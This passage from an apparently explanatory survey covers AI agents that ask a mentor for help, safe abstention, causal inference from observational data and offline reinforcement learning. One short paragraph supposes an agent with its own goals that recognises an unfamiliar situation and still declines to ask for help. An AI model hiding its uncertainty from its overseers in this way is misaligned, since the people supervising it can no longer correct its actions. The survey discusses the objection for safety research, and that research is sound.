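2. Among the unfamiliar situations in which it has already asked for help, it finds the closest one where the mentor took that same action.
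3. If even that one is farther away than a threshold ε, the agent asks the mentor, does what the mentor does and stores the answer.
4. Otherwise it takes the provisional action.

The agent also asks the mentor at random moments, as a check, and lowers the weight of every policy that would have chosen differently from the mentor. This reweighting keeps the number of wrong actions small, and the threshold limits the added risk of each one to L × ε. Lowering the threshold reduces that risk but makes the agent ask more often.

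Regret in this setting compares two separate runs from the same starting point, one by the mentor and one by the agent. If the mentor's run leads to lasting high rewards and the agent's run leads into a trap, the agent's regret grows with every step. This is the comparison that asymptotic optimality leaves out. Plaut and colleagues prove that both the regret and the number of questions are sublinear. Leaving aside constants and slowly growing factors, both are at most:

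T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

Here n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With one dimension this is T^(3/4), or 1,000 questions in 10,000 steps and a million questions in 100 million steps. The agent never stops asking, but the share of steps on which it asks falls from 10% to 1%. With ten dimensions, the run must be about four million times as long for that share to halve. The result shows that an agent can learn safely while becoming more independent, which nobody had proved for settings this general. It is of little use for forecasting how often a real robot would need help.

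### Abstaining when there is no mentor

Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, replaced the mentor with the option of doing nothing. In each round the learner receives an input and either commits, by running a policy it already has, or abstains. If it abstains, its reward is always 0 and it doesn't find out what reward committing would have given. If it commits, its reward is at most 1, but there is no limit to how negative the reward can be.

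The learner needs some initial information, so Liaw and Plaut assume one reference input where committing gives a reward above 0. Inputs further from this point are less familiar. The reward changes by at most a constant L per unit of distance. The inputs are independent draws from the same distribution.

Under the caution rule, the learner always abstains outside a trusted region around the reference point. For a run of T rounds, the region's radius is the natural logarithm of T, or about 13.8 for a million rounds. With that radius, the reward inside the region can't fall much below −13.8 × L, which limits the harm from committing there. The learner divides the region into small boxes and commits in each box until the evidence shows that the average reward there is below 0, even after a generous allowance for chance and for variation within the box. From then on, it abstains in that box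 too.

Liaw and Plaut prove two impossibility results, one about bold learners and one about the limits of what cautious learners can achieve. The first applies when extreme inputs are common enough that the average distance from the reference point is infinite. In that case, for some reward functions, a learner that always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret, because a single very unfamiliar input can cause an arbitrarily large loss. Many standard algorithms have this flaw because they begin by trying every option once.

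The other result concerns inputs that are all far away, at a distance of T. The reward for committing might always be 1 or always be 1 − L × T, and the learner can find out which only by committing. With T = 1,000 rounds and L = 1, a learner that commits even once loses 999 in the bad case, while one that never commits forgoes 1,000 in the good case. No algorithm can keep the loss small in both cases, so none can guarantee sublinear regret.

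For any fixed distribution of inputs, the caution rule achieves sublinear regret, though it can be close to linear when many inputs fall outside the trusted region. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that their model has no true traps, because a long enough run can make up for any single loss. The model also applies only where doing nothing is safe. This is true of a program that screens loan applications, which can pass a case to someone else, but not of a car in the fast lane, which can't safely stop making decisions.

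### Whether the assumptions hold

If an agent is guaranteed only to do almost as well as its mentor, and the mentor's policy leads to a crash once a year, the agent's may too. Plaut, Zhu and Russell argue that high-stakes uses should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to drop a use if no such mentor exists. The mentor's safety matters more than their skill. According to Plaut and colleagues, Vanessa Kosoy showed in 2019 that, with a finite number of situations, an agent can eventually outdo a mediocre mentor, as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one.

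A learner can also correct an expert who is sometimes wrong. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives a method whose regret grows only slightly faster than √T, but the proof assumes a limit on the loss in any one round, and the method does not protect against a first wrong answer that leads to catastrophe.

A mentor who demonstrates actions is safer than one who approves or vetoes the agent's proposals, if the mentor's own habits are safe. Cohen and colleagues point out that people may never carry out some dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and they might not see the danger if an agent proposed it.

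Even a perfect mentor has limited time. If a thousand copies of an agent each take 500 actions an hour and ask for help with 1% of them, the mentor gets 5,000 questions an hour. If each question takes a minute to answer, keeping up would take more than 80 people. Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that people shouldn't deploy agents for high-stakes work unless they can supervise them at least partially, but expects commercial pressure to push the other way. An agent also needs something safe to do while it waits for an answer.

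The least realistic assumption in the proofs is that the agent can measure distances between situations exactly and so tell when one is unfamiliar. Trinh and Plaut (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested what happens without this ability in CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player has to collect a coin. During training the coin is always at the right end of the level, and the agent learns to run to the right. When the coin is somewhere else, the agent jumps over it and keeps going. Asking for help improved the agent's results, but when the decision to ask depended on its internal state, it asked only after making mistakes. That internal state did not seem to represent the coin, so the agent could hardly recognize a coin in a new place as unfamiliar.

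In later CoinRun tests that Plaut describes, several sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar situations did no better than asking for help at random. One of the two best methods gave the agent a fixed chance of asking on every step, so the longer it went without finding the coin, the more likely it was to have asked. This works because running to the wrong place is harmless in CoinRun, but it would be far too slow if the wrong place were a trap.

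Results with language models are somewhat more encouraging. Plaut and collaborators gave 12 models 144 tasks that involved using software tools, and told them to quit if they could not rule out bad consequences. Another model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. On average, safety rose by 0.40, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. The experiment didn't test instructions that only urged the models to be careful, so it isn't clear that quitting caused the improvement. An instruction is also a weak safeguard, as the deletion of PocketOS's database showed.

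An agent with goals of its own might recognize an unfamiliar situation and still choose not to ask for help. Plaut accepts this objection and says that asking for help is meant to be part of training an agent to have the right goals, not a way to catch an agent that already has the wrong ones. The training is meant to leave the agent uncertain about its true objective, so that it has a reason to ask.

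The agent in the 2025 proof starts with no knowledge and learns only from the mentor's answers, which is one reason it needs so many. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving it a dataset recorded in advance, so that it wouldn't have to ask about every kind of situation. How much this would help depends on whether the data show what actions do or only which things tend to happen together.

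## What passive data can and cannot show about cause and effect

A hospital's records can make a drug look worse than it is if doctors reserved it for the sickest patients. Researchers may be able to correct for this using the same records, depending on what the hospital recorded and what is known about how doctors chose who got the drug.

### A drug that looks harmful

Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients with the same illness, 500 of them mild cases and 500 severe. The doctors think that severe cases need a certain drug more, so they give it to 400 of those and to only 100 of the mild ones. The records show these results:

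| Patients | Took the drug | Of whom recovered | Did not take it | Of whom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 95 (95%) | 400 | 360 (90%) |
| Severe | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| All | 500 | 295 (59%) | 500 | 400 (80%) |

Patients who took the drug recovered more often than those who didn't, by 5 percentage points among mild cases and 10 among severe cases. Overall, though, they recovered less often, by 21 points, which makes the drug look harmful. Severity confounds the overall comparison, because most of the patients who took the drug were severe cases, who recover less often whether or not they take it.

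To adjust for it, one takes the recovery rates within each group and weights them by the group's share of all 1,000 patients, which here is half for both:

With the drug: 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 50% = 72.5%

Without the drug: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65%

If severity is the only confounder, giving the drug to everyone instead of no one would raise the recovery rate by 7.5 points. The general rule is the adjustment formula:

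P(Y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(Y | x, z) × P(z)

The sum runs over the values z of the confounder. The raw rate P(Y | x) also averages the rates within groups, but it weights each group by its share of the patients who took the drug, only 20% of whom were mild cases. The formula weights each group by its share of all patients, because those shares would apply if everybody took the drug.

The formula gives the drug's effect only if the doctors' choices were as good as random among patients of the same severity. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, call this condition unconfoundedness. It fails if, for example, the doctors also favoured patients with strong hearts and nobody recorded which patients had them. Each severity group must also contain both treated and untreated patients, a condition called overlap. If the doctors had given the drug to all 500 severe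 cases, the records would contain no untreated severe cases for comparison. The adjustment should use only factors that the drug cannot change. If the drug works by lowering fever, comparing patients with the same fever on the third day would hide its benefit.

Researchers can check overlap by counting patients, but they cannot check unconfoundedness directly, because it is a claim about how patients would have fared with the treatment they did not get. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves that adjustment works when a model includes every common cause, and adds that this assumption fails in most real problems.

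### If nobody recorded severity

If severity wasn't recorded, only the last row of the table is available. That row would look the same whether the drug raises recovery by 7.5 points and doctors gave it to the sickest patients, or the drug lowers recovery by 21 points and doctors assigned it at random.

In 1990 the economist Charles Manski worked out how much such records show if one assumes nothing about the doctors' choices. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) derives his result by splitting the unknown quantity into a part that the records contain and a part that they don't. Let X be 1 for patients who took the drug and 0 for the others, and let Y₁ stand for recovery if a patient takes the drug, whether or not they really did. Then:

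P(Y₁) = P(Y₁ | X = 1) × P(X = 1) + P(Y₁ | X = 0) × P(X = 0)

The records supply every term except P(Y₁ | X = 0), the chance that patients who went without the drug would have recovered with it. That chance could be anything from 0 to 1. So if all 1,000 patients had taken the drug, at least the 295 who really recovered on it would have done so, and at most those 295 plus all 500 of the others, which makes 795. By the same reasoning, between 400 and 900 would have recovered if nobody had taken it. The drug's effect therefore lies between these limits:

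Lowest: 29.5% − 90% = −60.5 points

Highest: 79.5% − 40% = +39.5 points

The range is 100 points wide, and *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) states that this is true for any outcome between 0 and 1. The missing outcomes with the drug add P(X = 0) to the width and the missing outcomes without it add P(X = 1), which sum to 1. The range also always contains zero, because the records cannot rule out that every patient would have had the same outcome either way. Records alone therefore can never show whether a drug does more good than harm.

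More records of the same kind reduce sampling error but don't narrow the limits. With a million patients in the same proportions, there are a million missing outcomes instead of a thousand, and the limits are still −60.5 and +39.5. The recovery rate of 59% has a margin of error of about 4 points with 500 patients on the drug and about 0.14 points with 500,000. A researcher who ignored severity would therefore become more certain that the drug lowers recovery by 21 points. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, separates the problem of missing outcomes from sampling error by first asking what a researcher could learn if they already knew the full distribution that the data come from.

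Assumptions can narrow the range. Suppose the doctors gave the drug to sicker patients, who on average would have done no better than the others under either treatment. Then at least 59% of the patients who went without the drug would have recovered on it, and at most 80% of those who took it would have recovered without it. This raises the lower limit to 59% − 80%, or −21 points. If one also assumes that the drug never harms anyone, the lower limit rises to zero. The upper limit stays at +39.5 points in both cases.

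The second assumption largely determines the answer before the data are examined. Molinari recommends starting with the range of answers that the data alone allow, then reporting how each further assumption changes it, so that readers can see how much of a conclusion comes from the data. The economists Koopmans and Reiersøl warned in 1950 against choosing assumptions because they lead to a definite answer.

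An instrument can also narrow the range. This is something that affects the outcome only by changing who gets the treatment, such as a reminder about the drug that a health service sends to randomly chosen doctors. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) explains that the average effect often remains unknown with an instrument, even in large samples. Some doctors would prescribe the drug with or without the reminder, and others would not prescribe it either way, so the data show little about how their patients would have done under the other choice. The average effect becomes known if the instrument can push the chance of treatment close to 0 and close to 1, but the study is then almost a randomized trial. In this example, the health service also had to intervene by sending the reminders.

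### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels. The first two, association and intervention, correspond to seeing and doing in the barometer example. The third level is counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened in a particular case if someone had acted differently. An example is whether a headache that went away after an aspirin would have gone away without it.

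The same drug can look very different at different levels. In an invented example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a quarter of the population is naturally resistant to a disease. Only resistant people develop high blood pressure, and doctors usually prescribe the drug to patients with high blood pressure. The drug helps resistant patients and harms everyone else. Of the patients who take it, 74% survive, while 32% of those who don't take it survive. But if officials made everyone take the drug, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if they banned it.

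Among the untreated patients, about 89% of those who survived would have died if they had taken the drug, and the drug would have saved only 2% of those who died. The doctors chose their patients well, but giving the drug to everyone would be a disaster.

A randomized trial answers questions about interventions but leaves many counterfactual questions open. Suppose half the treated patients in a trial recover, and so do half the untreated patients. The treatment may do nothing, or half the patients may recover only if they get it and the other half only if they don't. Both possibilities produce the same trial results. A patient who took the treatment and died would have died anyway in the first case, but would have recovered without it in the second.

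Nobody can both give a patient a treatment and withhold it at the same time. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) discusses an objection from the statistician Philip Dawid, who called it metaphysical to speak of the outcomes with and without treatment together. The book agrees that no data could refute a claim about how the two outcomes are related within one person, but points out that data can refute claims about each outcome separately. According to *3 layer causal hierarchy*, answering a counterfactual question requires a structural model of how outcomes come about, or at least knowledge of some of its properties. This knowledge is needed to decide whether a drug killed a particular patient, but usually not to decide whether to approve the drug.

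### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data from one level almost never determine all the answers at the level above. They use structural causal models, which specify a rule for computing each variable from its direct causes and background factors, and the probabilities of those factors. Two models may have all the same associations but imply different effects for an intervention. The two levels "collapse" for a model if its associations are enough to determine the effects of all interventions. The levels of intervention and counterfactuals can collapse in the same sense.

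Here, "almost never" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over all models would have a collapse with probability zero. A collapse is still possible, just as a dart with an infinitely fine tip could hit the exact centre of a board, even though the probability of that is also zero.

With association and intervention, however, there are no exceptions, because every model has a rival with the same associations but different effects of intervention. If the variables in the true model are related in any way, a single hidden cause can reproduce the whole pattern without any of them affecting another. In the hospital example, the hidden cause would sort patients into four types: 295 who take the drug and recover, 205 who take it and don't recover, 400 who recover without it, and 100 who neither take it nor recover. The drug would have no effect, but the last row of the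 table would be the same.

The exceptions are all cases where experiments settle counterfactual questions. For example, if a lamp always lights when its switch is on and never when it is off, experiments with the switch also show what would have happened on any past occasion had the switch been set differently. Engineers deliberately build many devices like this, so the zero probability of drawing an exception at random is a poor guide to how often people meet one in practice. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) distinguishes assumptions based on expert knowledge from those that researchers justify only by saying they exclude a negligible share of the possible models.

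Bareinboim and colleagues stress that causal inference from observations is still possible despite the theorem. It requires assumptions, which researchers often state as a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. If the diagram is right and includes every common cause, observational data are enough to calculate the effect of any intervention.

If a common cause is hidden, the effect of an intervention can only sometimes be calculated from passive data. In one example, two models produce identical observations and share a diagram in which X affects Y and a hidden factor affects both. Yet setting X to 1 gives a 62.5% probability that Y equals 1 in one model and 25% in the other.

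Observations cannot always determine the diagram either. Suppose three lamps stand in a row. The left lamp is on half the time, and each of the others copies its left-hand neighbour, with an error 10% of the time. If someone switches on the left lamp, the right one will be on 82% of the time. Now suppose instead that the right lamp is on half the time and each of the others copies its right-hand neighbour, with the same error rate. Someone who only watches will see each combination of lamps as often as before, but switching on the left lamp will no longer affect the right one, which will be on 50% of the time.

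### Job training and the wrong comparison group

None of this shows how far a typical observational study is from the truth. To measure that, researchers can take a question that a randomized trial has already answered, estimate the same effect from observational data, and compare the two results.

The economist Robert LaLonde published a famous comparison of this kind in 1986. In the 1970s, an American program called the National Supported Work demonstration offered up to 12 months of training to people with very poor job prospects, including former prisoners, former drug addicts and women on welfare. The organizers assigned places at random. The trial showed that the program raised 1978 earnings by about $886 for men and $851 for women in the samples LaLonde used.

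LaLonde then set aside the people who had been randomly refused a place and compared the trainees with people from two national surveys, as a researcher without a trial would have to do. Seven standard methods of adjustment gave widely varying estimates, many of them large and negative. Tests of how well each method fitted the data did little to help pick one that agreed with the trial. The people in the surveys were very different from those in the trial. Men in the trial had earned about $3,000 in 1975, while men in the two surveys had earned about $14,000 and $19,000.

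In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba came to the opposite conclusion. They used a subset of the men for whom 1974 earnings were also available, and estimated each person's propensity score, the probability of being in the program given their background. They compared trainees only with survey members who had similar scores. Their estimates were close to the $1,794 that the trial found for this subset.

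Imbens and Xu reanalyzed these data with ten methods, some based on machine learning. With men from the first survey as the comparison group, every method that adjusted for background gave a positive estimate, and several were close to $1,794. After Imbens and Xu removed people who had no close counterpart in the other group, the estimates clustered around $1,911, the trial's result for the men who remained.

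Estimates from the second survey ranged from $4 to $2,420 before this trimming. Afterwards they were all negative, although the trial's result for those men was $306. The samples were small enough that chance could explain that gap. Most estimates were also negative for LaLonde's original sample of men, whose 1974 earnings were not available.

Imbens and Xu also ran a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there can't be one. The training took place after 1975, so it could not have changed what people earned that year. The trial data correctly showed an effect close to zero, but with either survey, every method showed a large loss of earnings. The trainees evidently differed from the survey members in ways that the remaining background data did not capture, so the match with the first survey was probably partly luck. Imbens and Xu think that match may have given researchers false confidence.

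Even when the average was right, the estimates for particular kinds of trainee were wrong. They ranged from a loss of $5,667 to a gain of $7,102 with the first survey, but only from a loss of $236 to a gain of $3,817 in the trial. An official who used the survey estimates to decide whom to train would have turned away many people the program helped.

Some observational data do pass a placebo test. Imbens and Xu give the example of a survey of Massachusetts lottery players, which researchers used to study how prize size affects later earnings. Chance played a large part in how much each player won, though players who bought more tickets had better odds. The data also included each player's earnings for the six years before the win, so researchers could adjust for some of those years and use others for the test.

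### Hormone therapy and the missing first year

Adjusting for people's backgrounds can't correct a study that starts following them too late. By 1998, observational studies had convinced many doctors that hormone therapy for menopause protected women's hearts. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* reports that in a pooled analysis of these studies, women who took combined estrogen and progestin had a 34% lower risk of coronary heart disease than women who did not. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a randomized trial of more than 16,000 women, found a 29% higher risk of coronary heart disease and 41% more strokes with the same type of therapy. By then, hormones had been the most commonly prescribed drugs in the United States.

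A commentary titled *Point* attributes the contradiction to when the studies started following women. In randomized trials, combined hormones raised the risk of heart attack mainly in the first years of use. The observational studies enrolled women who were already taking hormones, most of whom were past that period.

Passive data can make a harmful drug look protective when a study includes only users who have already taken the drug for some time. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 women would have a heart attack in a few years, and the drug brings it on within a year. If a study enrols users only after they have taken the drug for at least a year, it misses these heart attacks among users because they happened before enrolment, but still counts them among women who never took the drug. The drug then seems to prevent heart attacks when it actually made them happen sooner.

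When researchers reanalyzed the observational part of the Women's Health Initiative by how long the women had already taken hormones, the results for coronary heart disease agreed with the trial's. In an earlier trial in women with heart disease, the results also varied with time on hormones. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* reports that coronary events were 52% more common with hormones in the first year and 33% less common in the fourth and fifth. The later figure is weaker evidence, because the women still in a trial after several years are no longer two randomly chosen groups.

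Timing may not explain everything. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy* covers 26 trials and 47 observational studies published from 2000 to 2019. In the observational studies, hormone users still had a 21% lower risk of heart attack. The women in the trials were older and had more underlying disease. Both kinds of study found that hormones increase the risk of blood clots in the veins.

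*Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* describes the mistake as a failure to imitate any trial someone could have run. A trial would compare women who start taking hormones with women who don't, and count everything that happens from that day on. In target trial emulation, researchers first write down the trial they would like to run, including who may enter, which treatments to compare and when follow-up begins. They then follow that plan as closely as existing records allow.

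### How often emulations match trials

The largest test of this approach is RCT-DUPLICATE, whose main results were published in 2023. Its researchers used three American insurance claims databases to emulate 32 drug trials. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials* describes how they chose trials that mattered to regulators and whose patients, treatments and outcomes appeared in claims data. This selection made the emulations more likely to succeed.

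The correlation between the results of the emulations and the trials was 0.82, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall together exactly. For 16 trials that the researchers could imitate more closely, it was 0.93, though they analysed this subgroup only after the fact. Both figures appear in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a broader review of 106 pairs of emulations and trials from 49 studies.

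In this wider collection the correlation was only 0.58. Among 62 pairs where the emulation imitated the trial more closely, it was 0.83. In 79% of all pairs, the difference between the two results was small enough for chance to explain. About 95% should pass this test if chance were the only source of differences, and imprecise studies pass it easily. The emulation and the trial agreed on whether the treatment had a statistically significant effect, and in which direction, in only half the pairs.

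The errors mostly cancelled out. The average ratio of the emulations' results to the trials' would have been above 1 if the emulations had exaggerated the risks in the treated groups, and below 1 if they had understated them. It was 0.97, which is compatible with no overall error. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* found a similar median ratio, 0.92, across 29 earlier reviews of drug studies, but in 17.6% of comparisons the observational and trial results differed significantly and pointed in opposite directions. A doctor who has to rely on one study of one drug can therefore take little reassurance from these averages.

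Wang and colleagues found that results from patient records agreed less with trial results when a treatment took a long time to work, perhaps because patients in ordinary care stop taking their drugs sooner than patients in trials. Results also tended to agree less when the records described outcomes poorly or the patients differed from those in the trial. In two studies that used records from American veterans and Medicare, 98.8% of the patients were men, compared with 66% in the trial, and neither study matched the trial's result.

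A reanalysis of 29 pairs from RCT-DUPLICATE also linked poorer matches to treatments that begin in hospital, which claims data don't show, and to trials in which patients had to stop an existing medicine. Still, the best combination of features that Wang and colleagues found explained only about 10% of the variation in how well pairs matched.

The point at which a study starts counting follow-up time can change its result, even when the patients are the same. A Swedish team used one registry to emulate IDEAL, a trial of when to start dialysis, and found almost no difference in deaths, as the trial had. Traditional analyses that mishandled time reversed the association between treatment and death. A common error of this kind is immortal time bias. Suppose a study counts patients as treated from the day of diagnosis because they received a drug six months later. None of them can have died in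 those six months, because anyone who did would have been counted as untreated.

Another weakness of nearly all this evidence is that the researchers could look up the trial results beforehand. Every emulation in the review by Wang and colleagues was done after the trial's results were published, and only 17 of the 49 studies had publicly registered their plans. Failed emulations may have gone unpublished. In an earlier comparison cited by the review, 16 observational studies published before the matching trials markedly overestimated how well treatments worked. Those studies were not explicit emulations, so poorer design may explain part of the overestimate.

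### When software chooses who gets the treatment

Wang and colleagues conclude that mismatches come mainly from differences in design, not from an inherent weakness of observational data. Advertising on Facebook allows a test in which the design hardly differs. The company runs randomized trials in which it withholds an advertiser's campaign from a control group and offers it to everyone in a second group, though only some of them see the advertisement. A researcher can ignore the control group and compare users in the second group who saw the advertisement with those who did not. This comparison covers the same campaign and weeks as the trial and counts purchases in the same way.

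*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) made this comparison for 663 trials, after an earlier study of 15. Its two observational methods used deep learning to adjust for more than 5,000 facts about each user, including past purchases from the advertiser and Facebook's own estimates of how likely the user was to respond. It reports results as "lift", the percentage by which an advertisement increases the number of people who take a given action.

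| Action | Median lift in the trials | Better observational method | Other observational method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

An advertiser who relied on the better method would think that ads produced almost five times as many purchases as they really did. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019) notes that most firms have nothing else to rely on, because they don't or can't run experiments.

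The confounder in this case is the software that delivers the advertisements. Each time a user could see an advertisement, Facebook runs an automatic auction whose result depends partly on how likely that user is to respond, so the people who see an advertisement are often people who would have bought the product anyway. Researchers could in principle adjust for everything that went into each auction, but platforms typically don't keep those details, because there are probably billions of auctions a day with hundreds of data points each. Gordon and colleagues regard this as a problem with the data more than with the methods.

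These results fit the idea that an observational study fails when who gets a treatment depends strongly on the expected outcome, in ways that nobody recorded. They are hard to reconcile with the view that differences in design explain most failures. Both methods did better for campaigns aimed at new customers than for campaigns aimed at people who had already shown an interest. They also did better when a smaller share of users saw the advertisement, which left more unexposed users for comparison.

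The same idea would explain why many drug emulations succeed. A doctor choosing between two similar drugs often has no strong reason to expect a patient to do better on one than the other, so the choice is closer to random. An automated system designed to pick the people most likely to respond leaves much less to chance. If it doesn't store the basis for each choice, its records may be harder to learn from than a doctor's, however many there are.

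Most observational studies have no trial to check them against. A researcher can still use existing data to find out how people came to receive the treatment, discard those who have no counterpart in the other group, and run a placebo test. Failing a placebo test is a good reason to distrust a result, though LaLonde's data fail it even where the main estimate happens to be right. Passing is a weaker reason to trust one, because a hidden factor may affect the real outcome without affecting the outcome used in the test.

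## Choosing actions from logged data

A hospital that knows a drug's average effect still has to decide which patients should get it, when to start, and what to do if it fails. Offline reinforcement learning addresses these decisions together by learning a policy from a fixed log of past decisions. Jiang and Xie (2025) present it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* as a way to learn about patients, students and customers, who are hard to simulate accurately and could be harmed by a learner's experiments.

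### From a log to a policy

Each log entry records the situation, the action somebody took, the reward that followed, and the next situation. In intensive care, an entry might cover one hour, with the patient's measurements as the situation and a dose as the action.

The learner uses these entries to estimate the value of each action in each situation, meaning the total reward to expect from taking that action and acting well afterwards. It applies this rule:

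value of an action = reward now + γ × value of the best action in the next situation

The number γ is slightly below 1 and discounts later rewards. If an action can lead to different situations, the learner averages over them. It starts with arbitrary values and applies the rule to the whole log repeatedly until the values settle. When there are too many situations to list, a neural network or simpler function estimates the values. The resulting policy takes the action with the highest value in each situation.

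### Why the highest estimate is often too high

Suppose 16 drugs each cure half of all patients, and the log contains four patients for each drug. Each drug has a 1 in 16 chance of curing all four by luck, so there is about a 64% chance that at least one does. If the log also contains a drug that cured 700 of 1,000 patients, a learner that picks the highest average will often choose a lucky drug that is really 20 percentage points worse. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of many estimates tends to be too high by chance.

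A longer log doesn't help if the extra entries only repeat an action that has already been tried many times. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two actions whose rewards vary by chance, averaging 1 for the good action and 0 for the bad one. Every entry in the log but one records the good action. However long the log is, the single trial of the bad action has about a 16% chance of beating the good action's average, and a learner that chooses the action with the higher average then picks the bad one.

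Long sequences of decisions make this worse. The estimated value of an action includes the estimated value of the best action in the next situation, so an overestimate in one situation also raises the estimates for every action that leads to it. The policy may then steer towards situations that the log hardly covers. A learner that could act would reach those situations, get less reward than estimated and lower its estimate. An offline learner can't make this correction until somebody uses its policy on real people.

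### Subtracting a margin

Pessimism replaces each average with a low estimate. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a result called Hoeffding's inequality states that the average of n independent trials is within this distance of the true value, with probability at least 1 − δ:

√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. Suppose a log contains 1,000 trials of action A, four of action B and none of action C:

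| Action | Trials | Average reward | Margin | Low estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| B | 4 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| C | 0 | unknown | unknown | 0 |

A learner that compares averages picks B, while a pessimistic learner picks A. B may be the better action, but it would need 16 successful trials in a row before its low estimate exceeded A's. With many actions the margins have to be wider, because a 95% margin can fail for one action in 20.

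If C is really worth 0.95, the pessimistic learner loses 0.25 on every decision and never finds out. More records from the same people won't help if those people never try C. A learner that explores can add the margin instead of subtracting it, which makes C look as if it might be worth 1, so it tries C. It would then discover the reward of 0.95, but if C were deadly, it would also discover that by trying C.

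### What the theory guarantees

Pessimism limits how much the learner can lose by choosing the wrong action. Suppose every low estimate is below the true value. The learner picks the action with the highest low estimate, so the true value of its choice is at least as high as any rival's low estimate. Its loss compared with a rival therefore cannot exceed the rival's true value minus the rival's low estimate. If A is really worth 0.70, the learner's choice is at most about 0.04 worse than A, no matter how many badly recorded actions the log contains.

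Jiang and Xie describe how this extends to whole policies. With enough data, a pessimistic learner does almost as well as any policy that the log covers well, even if the best policy is not one of those. Without pessimism, the standard proofs require the log to cover every policy under consideration. If each of 20 steps offers two choices that always lead to different places, the log must cover more than a million paths.

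The coverage coefficient measures how well a log covers a policy. For each combination of situation and action, one divides the share of time that the policy would spend on it by its share of the log. The coefficient is the largest of these ratios:

C = max [ share under the policy / share in the log ]

If giving a certain drug to patients with kidney failure would make up 10% of a policy's decisions but makes up only 0.5% of the log, C is at least 20. If the log matches the policy exactly, C is 1. In the example above, C is about 1 for always choosing action A, 251 for always choosing action B and infinite for always choosing action C.

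The amount of data needed grows in proportion to this coefficient. Chen and colleagues show that, leaving aside constants and slowly growing factors, a pessimistic learner comes within ε of the best policy's total reward after this many entries:

S × C / ( (1 − γ)³ × ε² )

Here S is the number of situations, and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead the learner looks. Halving the permitted loss takes four times as much data, and looking twice as far ahead takes eight times as much. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, points out that when C is infinite, reliable improvement is impossible without further assumptions. Steier advises estimating coverage before using a learned policy, and holding off to collect more data if coverage is poor.

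That formula applies when the learner can list all situations. In larger problems it has to estimate values with a family of functions, and the guarantee depends on the family. In the version that Jiang and Xie present, the family must contain the true value function of every policy under consideration. Also, for the policy that the learner is to match, applying the value rule to any function in the family must give a function in the family. Enlarging the family can break this second condition, because the rule's result for each added function must also be in the family. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed in 1996 that without this condition the estimates can grow without limit, even with infinite data and a family that has one adjustable number and contains the right answer.

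Some popular methods estimate only the value function of the best policy. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) proved in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that a family containing this function is not enough, even if the log covers the best policy well and the family satisfies the condition about the value rule.

In their construction, the learner first chooses between two doors, each of which leads to one of many middle rooms. The middle rooms behind one door all lead to a final room where the logged action gives a reward of 1. Those behind the other door lead to a final room where only one of two unlogged actions gives a reward of 1, so the learner would have to guess. It therefore needs to know which door is which. But the log consists of separate steps, and the learner can connect a door to a final room only if the same middle room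 appears in two entries, once after a door and once before a final room. With a million middle rooms, that takes on the order of a thousand entries, and the number grows with the square root of the number of rooms. The good door also gives a slightly higher reward, but if the difference is tiny, detecting it can take even more data.

The learner in this example has only four candidate value functions but still cannot tell which policy is safe. Liu, Snyder and Wei identify extra conditions that make learning possible, such as a clear gap between the best action and the next best, or a penalty for straying from a reference policy.

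### Judging a new policy from old records

Someone who trains a program to recognize cats can measure its error rate on photographs that were not used in training. A policy is harder to test on old records, because they show only what happened after other people's choices.

The most direct method is importance sampling. It keeps the records in which people did what the new policy would have done, and gives each one more weight the less likely people were to take that action. If people had some chance of taking every action the policy would take, and those chances are known, the estimate is right on average. This works well for single decisions, such as which article to show a visitor.

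The method becomes unreliable over long sequences. If the logged decisions had a 50% chance of matching the policy at each of 20 steps, the chance that a record matches throughout would be (1/2)^20, or about one in a million, so an evaluation using a million patients' records would depend on about one of them. Even if the decisions matched 95% of the time, only 0.2% of records with 120 steps would match throughout. The method is therefore most reliable for policies that hardly differ from what people already do.

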